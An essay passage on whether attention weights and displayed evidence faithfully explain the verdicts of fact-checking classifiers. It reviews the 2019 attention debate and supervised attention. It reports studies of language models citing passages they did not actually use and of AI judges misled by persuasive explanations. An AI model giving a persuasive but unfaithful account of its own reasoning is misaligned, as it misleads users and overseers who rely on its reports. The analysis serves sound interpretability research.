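A developer can raise agreement with gold evidence just by averaging attention heads differently, as in the earlier example with two heads, although agreement may seem the most objective of the four because it doesn't depend on a reader's opinion. If the averaging rule is fixed, agreement can rise only if the weights change. Supervised attention changes them by training them to match gold evidence, but the direct path may still determine the verdict.

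The four quantities can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a model judges a true claim to be false, and the display shows the passage that it misread. A reader may reject the verdict because the explanation is so clear. Rated plausibility and acceptance would then be low, but rated clarity or satisfaction could be high. Yang, Du and Hu cite an earlier finding that people's satisfaction with explanations was not clearly related to their accuracy, and conclude that satisfaction cannot be the only standard.

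An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they would accept more correct outputs and fewer incorrect ones, even though the highlights do not reflect how the model reached its output.

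### The four combinations

An explanation can be faithful or unfaithful, and readers may or may not find it persuasive.

| | Persuasive | Unpersuasive |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The model refutes the date 1899 because of the sentence giving 1889, and the display shows that sentence. | The model refutes a health claim because of the website that one piece came from, and the display names the website. |
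| **Unfaithful** | The model refutes the date 1899 from stored knowledge, and the display shows the sentence giving 1889. | The model refutes the date 1899 because of the sentence giving 1889, and the display shows "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris." |

The website example could occur in a system like DeClarE, whose final layers receive a separate vector for the website that published each article. Suppose that swapping this vector reverses the verdict, while rewriting the article changes almost nothing. "Refuted, because of the website" would then be a faithful explanation. Most readers would want to know what the article said, and many would reject the verdict. The explanation would still be useful to a developer, because it shows that the verdict depends mainly on the source and very little on the content. Persuasiveness also depends on the audience, since a journalist who knows the website's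 record might accept the explanation.

When the verdict comes from stored knowledge, which the model learned in training, the reader has no reason to suspect this from the display. The passage is genuine and fits the verdict, which may well be correct. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, estimated how often language models answer from stored knowledge when they have retrieved passages to cite. They replaced a fact, such as a date, with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. If a model still gave the original fact, they classed the answer as coming from stored knowledge.

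Across six models, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the classifiable answers followed the model's memory instead of the altered passages. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89 to 100 percent of these answers carried a citation, about the same share as answers that followed the passages. The rates depend on the size of the change. For one model, the rate rose from 4.6 percent when the dates moved by 2 to 5 years to 16.3 percent when they moved by 120 to 200 years. The test shows only whether a model follows its memory or the passage when the two conflict. A model that overrides an altered passage may still have used the original one.

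Abbas and colleagues then tried a common automatic check, in which a second model judges whether the passages support the answer. It was no better than chance at identifying answers from stored knowledge. They attributed this to models citing passages that agree with their answers. In the test, however, the altered passages contradicted those answers, so the checking model must also have missed the changed dates. With unaltered passages, even a perfect check of support would not flag answers from stored knowledge, because the passages would agree with them.

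Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, estimate that roughly one in seven citations is unfaithful for questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers and found that this training did not make the citations more faithful.

Training on human explanations can also produce explanations that are persuasive but unfaithful. In a fictional example from Jacovi and Goldberg, a model rates a film review as negative because it mentions Iran, but highlights the word "disappointed". The model was rewarded for highlights like those people give, and people avoid citing a country's name as a reason for disliking a film. Similarly, a fact-checker trained to highlight evidence that annotators marked as relevant could display a relevant statistic even though it based its verdict on the speaker's identity.

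### The case for persuasive explanations

A fact-checker has to convince readers, and Guo and colleagues point out that simply calling a claim false often fails to do so and can even strengthen people's belief in it. They consider justification a normal part of journalism, and even more necessary when an opaque model produces the verdict.

A justification can also be good regardless of how the model reached its decision. A reliable sentence that gives the year as 1889 is a good reason to reject the claim about 1899, even if the model never used that sentence. Similarly, a reporter may first doubt a claim because of its tone, then find and publish documents that refute it. Readers judge the documents and have little need to know why the reporter first doubted the claim.

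A faithful explanation may give no reason to believe the verdict. It may correctly report that a website's identity led a model to refute a health claim, but this does not show that the claim is false. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes a related point about models in science. A faithful explanation describes what a model computes, and a good record of predictions can justify relying on the model, but the two together do not justify a claim about how the thing under study works.

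*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) accepts that plausible reasons have a social and communicative role, but argues that they do not identify what produced a decision. It cites evidence that people can give convincing reasons for a choice even when experimenters have secretly altered its outcome.

The case for persuasion assumes that the verdict is true, but a system produces the same kind of display when it is wrong. If the model had labelled the claim about 1899 "supported", the display might have shown a sentence about workers repainting the tower that year. Readers without independent knowledge cannot easily tell when a convincing justification accompanies a false verdict. They may also take the display as a sign that the system examined the evidence properly.

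A persuasive display can make readers follow a system more closely without helping them judge it. Suppose a system gives 100 verdicts, 80 of them correct, and readers accept 70 percent of both the correct and the incorrect ones. They accept 56 correct verdicts and reject 6 incorrect ones, so they judge 62 correctly. If a persuasive display raises acceptance to 90 percent for both, they accept 72 correct verdicts and reject 2 incorrect ones, so they judge 74 correctly. Readers are right more often because the system is more accurate than they are, but they catch only 2 of its 20 errors instead of 6.

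Studies with people suggest that this risk is real. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) reports an experiment with 320 participants in which written explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions and left accuracy about the same. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two other 2026 studies in which people often found language models' explanations persuasive even when the predictions were wrong.

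Jacovi and Goldberg consider the pursuit of plausibility an ethical problem. They argue that the user of an AI system wants to understand its decision and does not share the system's supposed goal of winning agreement. They liken an error presented with a persuasive explanation to a lie, and an error without one to an innocent mistake.

They suggest a procedure that offers supporting evidence without presenting it as the cause of the decision. The model first makes its prediction from the full input. A second component then selects part of the input, and a check confirms that the model makes the same prediction from that part alone. They designed this for words, but it works for knowledge pieces too. In the Eiffel Tower example, the sentence about 1889 would pass the check, because the model gives "refuted" a probability of 0.97 from that sentence alone. The sentence about Paris would fail,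 with a probability of 0.38. The check guarantees that the displayed piece is enough for the verdict, but the model may have relied on something else when it had the full input.

### Fidelity and intelligibility

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) designed explanations around users' own reasoning and tested them on the task of detecting fake product reviews. They first interviewed ten people, who said they recognise such reviews by signs such as excessive detail, contradictions and a promotional tone. The researchers then wrote a prompt that had ChatGPT 5.0 classify each review and justify the result with such signs. A second prompt turned the justification into a convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language.

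They compared these texts with highlighting that marked the words most relevant to a separate classifier's decision. Each of 166 participants saw both explanations for six reviews and compared them on a scale from −2 (strongly prefer highlighting) to +2 (strongly prefer the text). On average, participants preferred the text on every measure, with means of 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust, 1.20 for help with the decision and 1.04 for persuasiveness. The lowest mean was 0.83, for requiring less mental effort.

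These preferences are large, but they do not show that each quality improved separately. Apart from mental effort, the measures correlated at 0.87 to 0.99, so participants may have given much the same overall judgement five times. The language model had also classified all six reviews correctly, so trust in its verdicts was justified. The study therefore could not show whether the texts would have been as convincing if the verdicts had been wrong.

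Naveed and colleagues designed the prompts to reflect people's reasoning rather than the classifier's, and they did not measure faithfulness. They still asked participants, in one of the three questions on understandability, which explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent. Participants could not check the explanations against the model, so they could only say how transparent each one seemed.

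The researchers describe the problem as a dilemma in which an explanation may be faithful to the model but mean nothing to its users, or make sense to users but have little connection with what the model did. They propose "double accountability", which requires an explanation to make the model's decision procedure checkable and to tie the verdict to evidence that people can assess. They recommend testing both. For a fact-checker, this could mean measuring removal effects and asking readers to contest verdicts, some of which are wrong.

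### Automated judges

Developers increasingly use AI models to judge the output of other models, including answers that come with explanations. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as judges, all of which read both images and text. Each judge received an image, a question and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The main test kept the same 84 correct and 96 incorrect answers and changed only the explanations that came with them.

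| Explanation | Incorrect answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Explanations made the judges more willing to accept answers of both kinds. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate this willingness from the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. If R is the share of incorrect answers that a judge rejects and F the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

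discrimination: d′ = z(R) − z(F)

acceptance threshold: c = ½[z(R) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into the matching point on the standard normal curve. A lower c means that the judge accepts answers more readily. The averages in the table give a c of −0.46 without explanations and −0.84 with plain justifications, while d′ rises only from 0.54 to 0.61. Calculating the values for each judge separately, the researchers found an average fall in c of 0.39 for plain justifications and no clear change in discrimination.

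Total accuracy shows little of this effect, as in the invented example of the 100 verdicts. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points, from 58.3 percent, because the judges accepted more correct answers as well as more incorrect ones.

The content of the explanations seems to matter more than their presence. Generic text with no specific support for the answer made the judges slightly less willing to accept the answer, and reasoning copied from another question made them much less willing. Rhetoric added little, since among the 41 persuasion techniques the researchers tried, those with more persuasive language did not mislead the judges more.

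Persuasive explanations reduced the judges' rejection of incorrect answers from 84 to 77 percent even on 70 easy questions, which the judges themselves answered with 93.2 percent accuracy, so ignorance of the answer was not the only cause. In the main test, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more incorrect answers when they had explanations, while the eight open-source judges rejected about 20 percentage points fewer on average.

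These results apply only partly to displays of attention weights. A language model can make up an argument for a wrong answer, but an attention display can only select from passages that a search has returned. Its selection can still mislead, since the judges were swayed by what seemed to be specific support for a verdict, and a selected passage can seem to provide that. The study also tested models, so its percentages do not predict how people would respond.

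Changes to the prompt gave the judges some protection against persuasive explanations. Across ten judges, an instruction to decide conservatively raised the rejection rate for incorrect answers with such explanations by a relative 25 percent, and having the judge answer the question first raised it by 13 percent. The benefit varied widely between judges. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1 point.

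## The argument that attention weights explain a decision

Developers who show the top-weighted knowledge piece beside a verdict suggest that the model reached the verdict because of that piece. They rarely spell out why this should follow. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, wrote that they knew of no earlier formal test of the assumption. For a knowledge-augmented classifier, the argument needs four premises:

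1. The pieces reach the verdict only through the weighted sum, and nothing else decides it.
2. A piece with a larger weight has a larger influence on the verdict.
3. If the weights had been different, the verdict would have been different.
4. Each vector in the weighted sum stands for its own piece and no other.

A developer can check from a model's design whether the verdict has other sources and whether each vector comes from only one piece. How strongly the weights are linked to influence depends on what the model learned in training, so developers need experiments to measure it.

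### Other routes to the verdict

The first premise is already false in the Eiffel Tower example, because the claim also reaches the final layer by a direct path. This path's effect is fairly small, at −0.5. Suppose it were +2 instead, perhaps because most of the training claims that gave a year for a landmark were false, and the rest of the model stayed the same.

| | Direct path −0.5 | Direct path +2 |
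|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| Logit with all three pieces | 0.48 | 2.98 |
| Probability of "refuted" | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Probability without piece 2 (the date) | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Removal effect of piece 2 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

The two models would display identical weights. With the path at −0.5, removing the date changes the verdict to "supported". With the path at +2, the model returns "refuted" with or without the date. The claim alone gives "refuted" a probability of 0.88, and all the evidence adds only 0.07.

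Cutting the direct path is not a simple remedy, because checking a claim means comparing it with the evidence. In a model with separate encoding and a linear final layer, the sentence about 1889 has the same effect on the logit per unit of attention whether the claim says 1899 or 1889. To refute one claim and support the other, the model has to change its attention weights or use the direct path. A non-linear final stage can compare the claim with the evidence, but the claim then affects how much each piece of evidence contributes, so the logit no longer splits into one part for the evidence and another for the claim.

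If a model has a direct path, its attention weights can't show how much the evidence affected the decision, though the model may still use that evidence.

### Weights and influence

The second premise leaves out the value vector. With a linear final layer, the push of piece i is

w·vᵢ = ‖w‖ ‖vᵢ‖ cos θᵢ,

where ‖w‖ and ‖vᵢ‖ are the lengths of the two vectors and θᵢ is the angle between them. The push depends on the length and direction of the value vector, and the weight measures neither.

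If the vector for the sentence about Eiffel's company were long enough to give it a push of 12, the sentence would add 0.090 × 12 = 1.08 to the logit. That is more than the 0.98 added by the date, which has nearly three times the weight. The weights could be even more misleading if a push were negative. With a push of −1, the sentence about Paris would contribute −0.67, and a display of the piece with the highest weight would show, as the reason for "refuted", the one piece that counted against it.

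The removal effects in this example follow from a short formula. Let pᵢ be the push of piece i, and let P = Σⱼ aⱼpⱼ be the weighted average of all the pushes. If someone removes piece i and the model rescales the other weights to add up to 1, the logit falls by

[aᵢ / (1 − aᵢ)] × (pᵢ − P).

For the date, this is 0.325 × 3.02 = 0.98. For the sentence about Paris, it is 1.985 × (−0.98) = −1.95, so the logit rises. The weight determines only the first factor, which multiplies the difference between a piece and the average. If there is no difference, even a weight of 0.9 has no effect.

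Training may still make the weights correspond to influence. A model makes fewer errors if it gives high weights to pieces with useful content, so training favors such weights. This makes the second premise a reasonable guess about a trained model, although the arithmetic doesn't guarantee it.

### The dispute of 2019

In 2019, three papers tested how attention weights relate to the outputs of trained models. They studied attention over words or sentences in a single text or a pair of texts, not over retrieved knowledge.

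Jain and Wallace trained models to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. In their main models, a recurrent network read the text in both directions and produced a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. Attention gave each hidden state a weight, and only the weighted sum reached the final layer. For comparison, they also trained models with a simpler encoder that processed each word separately.

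They compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word while the weights stay fixed. The other was how much the output changed when they left the word out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Where the table gives a range, the average differed between predicted classes.

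| Task | Recurrent encoder, gradient | Recurrent encoder, leaving words out | Word-by-word encoder, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Posts about baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in medical records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |
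| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

With the recurrent encoder, the weights agreed only weakly with either the gradient or the leave-one-out measure. Jain and Wallace conceded that many irrelevant words, ranked in arbitrary order, could lower τ. But this noise should also have affected the word-by-word encoder, whose weights agreed much better with the measures. The two measures also agreed with each other more than the weights agreed with leave-one-out, except on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

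A later objection is that a low correlation between attention weights and another measure of importance counts against the weights only if the other measure is close to correct. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a 2021 study that made this point and found little agreement among a range of importance measures. The objection is weaker when the other measure comes from leaving words out, since that test records what the model does when a word is missing.

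Jain and Wallace then changed the weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was small, even when one word had most of the attention. One negative film review had a high weight on "waste", and shuffling its weights typically moved the predicted probability by only 0.006. But shuffling changed the output a lot when a model had found diabetes in a medical record, probably because a few words in such records are enough to identify the disease.

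They also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a text classifier's output by at most 0.01. The weights they found often had almost no overlap with the originals. For the film review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the prediction practically unchanged. They concluded that displaying the original weights would misleadingly suggest that "waste" was responsible for the prediction.

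In the Eiffel Tower example, too, swapping the weights of the sentences about Paris and the company leaves the logit at exactly 0.48, but the display now reads "refuted, because Eiffel's company built the tower". If the sentences about the date and the company swap weights, the probability falls to 0.47 and the verdict becomes "supported". The third premise therefore holds for only some changes to the weights. With the direct path at +2, reassigning the three weights never changes the verdict.

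Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items instead of reweighting them. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating. One type of model is fairly similar to a knowledge-augmented classifier because it turns each sentence into a vector and then attends to the sentences, usually ten or fewer. To remove a sentence, Serrano and Smith set its weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to add up to 1 and ran the final layer again.

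Removing the top-weighted sentence usually changed the output more than removing a random one. When it did not, the two sentences usually had similar weights. In 7.6 to 12.2 percent of documents across the four datasets, removing the top-weighted sentence changed the label and removing the random one did not. In 84 to 90 percent, neither removal changed the label. Repetition may partly explain why the label so often stayed the same, because several sentences in a question about sport could each be enough to identify the topic.

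They next removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the label changed. If a ranking puts the decisive items first, this should take few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In a model with two labels and a linear final layer, the gradient ranking orders the items by their push. For the Eiffel Tower claim, the attention ranking puts Paris first and the date second, and the verdict changes only after both are removed. The gradient ranking puts the date first, so the verdict changes after one removal.

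In every model whose encoder mixed information between items, the gradient ranking found a smaller decisive set at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. A smaller set shows that the attention ranking had not put the decisive items first, even if the gradient ranking is also incorrect. In models without such an encoder, attention generally did as well as the gradient or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

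Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiments with changed weights. A trained model computes its weights with the same parameters for every text, whereas Jain and Wallace searched for new weights for each text independently of those parameters. An average film review in their data has 179 words and therefore 179 weights, but the output is a single number, so other sets of weights that produce it are bound to exist. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests they considered fairer.

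Two of the tests establish what to expect of ordinary models. The first trains the model with equal weights on all words to see whether it needs attention. On two news datasets, equal weights lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01. The researchers dropped both datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The second test retrains the same model from eight random starting points. For medical records of patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much between these runs that a large difference in weights found by deliberate search was less impressive.

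A third test imposes the recurrent model's attention weights on a simple classifier that processes each word in isolation. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help the classifier.

| Dataset | Recurrent model, learned weights | Recurrent model, equal weights | Simple classifier, equal weights | Simple classifier, its own weights | Simple classifier, recurrent model's weights | Simple classifier, adversary's weights |
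|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia type | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Whole film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple classifier performed better with the recurrent model's weights than with weights it learned itself. The recurrent model's weights evidently contain information about which words matter for the task.

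The "adversary" in the last column comes from the fourth test, in which the researchers trained a new model to reproduce the original model's outputs with attention weights as different as possible. They measured the distance between two sets of weights on a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.69 (no overlap). On every dataset, they found a model with an average distance of at least 0.4 and about the same F1 score as the original. Models with very different attention weights can therefore make nearly the same predictions, although the differences were less extreme than in the text-by-text search.

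The simple classifier mostly did badly with weights from a more distant set of adversaries. For whole film reviews, the adversary had an F1 score of 0.905, but the simple classifier scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights. Presumably the adversary's recurrent network could move information to whichever words it attended to, while the simple classifier had only the words themselves. The third test therefore shows that ordinary training tends to put weight on informative words, but not that the original model depended on those words.

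Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only one possible ("existence does not entail exclusivity"), so finding an alternative set of weights does not make the original set false. If two retrieved sentences both give the date 1889, a model could refute the claim about 1899 by attending to either, and either set of weights would be a fair explanation.

This reply works when the alternative weights select another good reason. It works less well when attention can move to an irrelevant item without changing the verdict, because the original weights then made no difference. An experiment that only changes weights can't distinguish the two cases. Removing every piece that states the date would distinguish them, since the verdict should change only in the first case.

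Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that their results should make anyone who wants a single faithful account of how a model links inputs to outputs cautious, but they thought the results did not affect plausible explanations. The two sides disagreed about both the experiments and what an explanation has to do.

### Near-identical vectors

Arithmetic explains much of what Jain and Wallace found. Softmax weights produce an average, which always lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers averaged. In the Eiffel Tower example the pushes are 0, 4 and 0, so different weights can move the probability of "refuted" anywhere between 0.38 and 0.97. If the pushes were 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, the probability would stay between 0.71 and 0.75 whatever the weights were, even though a display could still show a weight of 0.9 on one piece.

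Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, found that the hidden states of recurrent networks point in similar directions. They measured this similarity by conicity, the average cosine between each vector and the mean of all the vectors. A conicity of 1 means all the vectors point in the same direction. Across their datasets, the average conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions.

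A recurrent network produces such states because it passes information along the text, so each state may summarise the whole text as well as its own word. This could also explain why attention often fell on words that mean little. In Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, punctuation marks made up 11.0 percent of the tokens but received 28.6 percent of the attention.

To test the explanation, Mohankumar and colleagues trained the same networks with a penalty on conicity. Conicity fell by 71 to 93 percent, and the relative change in accuracy ranged from −7.7 to +6.7 percent. Shuffling the attention weights now changed the output much more. On Yelp, the share of attention on punctuation fell to 3.1 percent, and the correlation between attention weights and gradients rose from 0.55 to 0.79. But that correlation fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.51, on the task closest to fact-checking,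 which is judging whether one sentence follows from another.

This is good evidence that similar hidden states were a cause of the problem, because reducing the similarity made the weights matter. But it doesn't show that attention weights explain the decisions of models trained in the ordinary way, because the new training produces a different model and its weights explain only that model's decisions.

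Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, calculated the prediction a model would make if all its attention were on a single word's hidden state. In ordinary recurrent models, most words, even neutral ones, gave nearly the same prediction as the full text. They called this a leakage of information between hidden states. On a dataset of world and business news, where 0.5 would be neutral, single words predicted the correct class with an average probability of 0.89. The average fell to 0.62 when they trained the model to keep each hidden state close to its own word.

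The constraint made the model's predictions depend more on the attention weights. On film reviews, shuffling the weights lowered the F1 score from 88.3 to 74.9 percent in the ordinary model and from 87.1 to 43.8 percent in the model with the constraint. With the weights intact, the constraint lowered the score by about one point.

Tutek and Šnajder also tried replacing the trained weights with equal ones, which lowered the ordinary film-review model's score by 10.0 points. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's earlier test on the same task, the loss was only 2.3 points because the model had equal weights throughout training and could adapt to them. A developer can train with equal weights to find out whether the task needs attention, or replace the weights after training to find out whether a finished model depends on them.

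### Whose content a vector contains

The fourth premise fails for words in a recurrent network because the hidden state at one word's position also contains information about other words. A high weight at the position of "was" may reflect information about "waste" that the network has carried there.

Attention weights work better as explanations when they cover whole pieces of knowledge that the model encodes separately, because each vector then depends on only one piece. The encoder can mix the words within a piece without weakening the explanation, because the display shows the whole piece.

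In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) describe a model of this kind that predicts which sections of a law apply to a case. The model encodes each sentence of the case description separately, then matches the text of each section against those sentences. Only the weighted sum of the sentence vectors reaches the final layers. The text of the section affects the weights but has no direct path to the output, so the model satisfies the first premise as well as the fourth. But it has three attention heads for each section and a non-linear layer after them, so a sentence's weight still doesn't equal its influence.

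Separate encoding may have reduced this model's accuracy. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights, its F1 score was 0.774, compared with 0.804 for an earlier model that lets parts of the case interact. The comparison is imperfect because Pawar and colleagues replaced every digit with a fixed character after noticing that some case descriptions mention the sections a model is supposed to predict.

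A vector can come from one piece alone and still lack some of its content, as it does when the digits are replaced. If a display showed the original sentence with its dates and sums of money, a reader might think one of those figures was the reason for the decision, although the model never received it. Less obviously, an encoder that compresses a long passage into one vector may keep the topic but lose the date.

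Joint encoding also undermines the premise, because it lets information move between pieces as it does between words in a recurrent network. Adding layers may make this worse. In a preliminary experiment by Tutek and Šnajder on film reviews, shuffling the attention weights lowered performance by 13.4 points with one recurrent layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. These figures don't carry over to transformers, which work differently and usually have dozens of layers, but information can move between pieces in transformers too.

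### From words to knowledge pieces

The same arithmetic applies to knowledge pieces. A piece's weight still does not reflect the length or direction of its value vector, and different weights can still produce the same verdict. However, the weights have less room to vary when there are few of them. The n weights must add up to 1 and, to preserve the output, give the same logit, which leaves n − 2 free to vary. That is 177 for a film review of 179 words, but only one for the three pieces about the Eiffel Tower.

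The low correlations from recurrent networks do not apply to pieces that a model encodes separately, for which the word-by-word encoder is a better comparison. Its weights correlated with the gradient at an average τ of 0.48 to 0.84 across all the tasks of Jain and Wallace. Serrano and Smith also found attention most informative when no encoder mixed the items. These results are encouraging, but they concern single words or the sentences of one document and are not measurements of a fact-checker. For pieces that a model reads together, the recurrent networks are the closer comparison.

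Vectors can also be similar without any mixing, because a search engine selects pieces for their resemblance to the claim. Ten passages about the Eiffel Tower may have similar vectors even if only one gives the completion date. If the encoder captures the topic better than the details, the model could put 90 percent of its attention on any of them with much the same result.

Conicity can mislead as a test for this when there are only a few vectors. A set of n mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length has a conicity of 1/√n. That is 0.10 for 100 words but 0.58 for three knowledge pieces, which is well within the range that Mohankumar and colleagues found for recurrent networks. With so few pieces, it is better to compare the pushes directly or shuffle the weights.

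Shuffling also has a limitation when there is a direct path, because a small change can mean either that the vectors are too similar or that the claim has already determined the verdict. In the Eiffel Tower example, the six possible arrangements of the weights give a median change in probability of 0.15 if the path is −0.5, but only 0.04 if it is +2, even though the pieces are equally distinct in both models.

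The 2019 experiments could not have revealed the second cause, because in Jain and Wallace's models even a question affected the answer only through the attention weights. A knowledge-augmented classifier with a direct path from the claim to the verdict could encode its pieces of knowledge separately, give them very different vectors, put the highest weight on the right one, and still base its verdict on the claim.

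### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have narrowed the dispute but not settled it. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) still calls the direct use of attention weights as explanations a matter of debate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* agrees with the critics that the weights are not unique, because different sets of weights could have produced the same output. Kadem and Zheng think weights are useful for forming a hypothesis about a model, which someone then has to test by intervening in the model. They therefore reject both wholesale dismissal and uncritical acceptance of them.

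Many newer methods build on attention. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scores each part of the input by how consistently it receives the maximum attention. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), methods that combine attention with gradients generally perform better than attention alone. This is consistent with the math, because the gradient supplies the information about the vector that the attention weight lacks.

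Some recent evidence comes from changing attention inside language models. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in four models of up to 3.2 billion parameters. Earlier work had suggested that these tokens help a model keep track of context. Average attention to them rose by 16 to 24 percent. Two models showed no significant improvement, gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the third, and the fourth seemed to get worse, although it had only two runs.

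Dangal and Shakya conclude that tokens such as articles and commas contribute through the content of their hidden states, not through the amount of attention they receive. The experiment is less informative about evidence, since these tokens contain no facts to check. They also confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions away, while some of the missing benefits were at distances of 40 to 90 positions. Their models are much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

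Developers still present attention weights as explanations, but some now also test them. Pawar and colleagues defend their use of weights by arguing that an explanation need not be the only good one for a decision. They also test whether the top-weighted sentences affect the prediction by removing them from each case.

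## Training attention to match the evidence people would cite

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for correct verdicts but puts no direct requirement on its attention weights. Supervised attention adds one. Annotators mark the gold evidence for each training example, meaning the knowledge pieces that a person would cite, and training then penalises the model both for wrong verdicts and for putting its weight on other pieces:

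total loss = verdict loss + λ × attention loss.

The number λ sets how much the attention loss counts. If the attention weights also match gold evidence on new examples, a display of the top-weighted pieces will look right to most people. The display will be faithful only if the model bases its verdicts on those pieces.

### What the attention loss constrains

With softmax weights and one gold piece, a common attention loss is −ln a, where a is the weight on the gold piece. In the Eiffel Tower example, the gold piece is the sentence giving the date. Its weight is 0.245, so the loss is 1.41. Suppose training raises this weight to 0.90, which lowers the loss to 0.11. At least two models could result. In both, the sentences about Paris and the company have no push.

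| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 |
| Attention loss | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Push of the date | 4 | 0.2 |
| Direct path | −0.5 | 2.92 |
| Probability of "refuted" | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Probability without the date | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Removal effect of the date | 0.58 | 0.01 |

Both models label the claim as refuted with the same confidence and cite the same sentence, but only Model A's prediction depends on that sentence. Their total losses on this claim are equal, so training on it does not favor Model A.

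Model B can perform competitively across a whole dataset only if the label can often be predicted from the claim alone. The danger is therefore greatest in tasks that a model can do without using its knowledge pieces.

### Unfair clauses in online contracts

Judging whether a contract clause is unfair may be such a task. Ruggeri and colleagues collected the terms of service of 100 online platforms, including Airbnb, Netflix and TikTok, and four legal experts analysed them over 18 months. The study covers five types of clause: those that limit the provider's liability, let it remove content, let it terminate the contract, let it change the contract unilaterally, or send disputes to arbitration.

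The experts also listed legal rationales for why each type of clause can be unfair, from 7 for unilateral changes to 28 for termination. One termination rationale is that the clause mentions termination "but does not state the grounds". A clause can have several rationales, and a liability clause from the storage company Box has seven.

The researchers trained a separate classifier for each clause type, with that type's rationales in its memory. A small neural network scores each rationale against the clause, and a sigmoid turns the scores into attention weights. The model then concatenates the weighted sum of the rationales with the clause's vector, so the final layers also receive the clause directly.

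The supervised version adds a margin loss for unfair clauses. It compares each rationale i that the experts assigned to the clause with each rationale j that they did not, and averages

max(0, γ − aᵢ + aⱼ)

over all such pairs. The margin γ is 0.5, so the loss is zero only when every assigned rationale has a weight at least 0.5 above every other one. For the Eiffel Tower claim, the sigmoid weights were 0.88 for Paris, 0.73 for the date and 0.50 for the company. With the date as gold evidence, the two pairs give losses of 0.65 and 0.27, an average of 0.46. Weights of 0.40, 0.90 and 0.10 would bring the loss to zero.

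The table gives the F1 scores and the share of unfair clauses for which the model used its memory. The classifier without memory is a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that had been the best available for this task.

| Clause type | F1, no memory | F1, memory without supervision | F1, memory with supervision | Memory use, without supervision | Memory use, with supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
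| Arbitration | 0.350 | 0.503 | 0.526 | 29.2% | 54.7% |
| Unilateral changes | 0.673 | 0.670 | 0.665 | 52.6% | 87.2% |
| Content removal | 0.538 | 0.596 | 0.606 | 7.4% | 14.8% |
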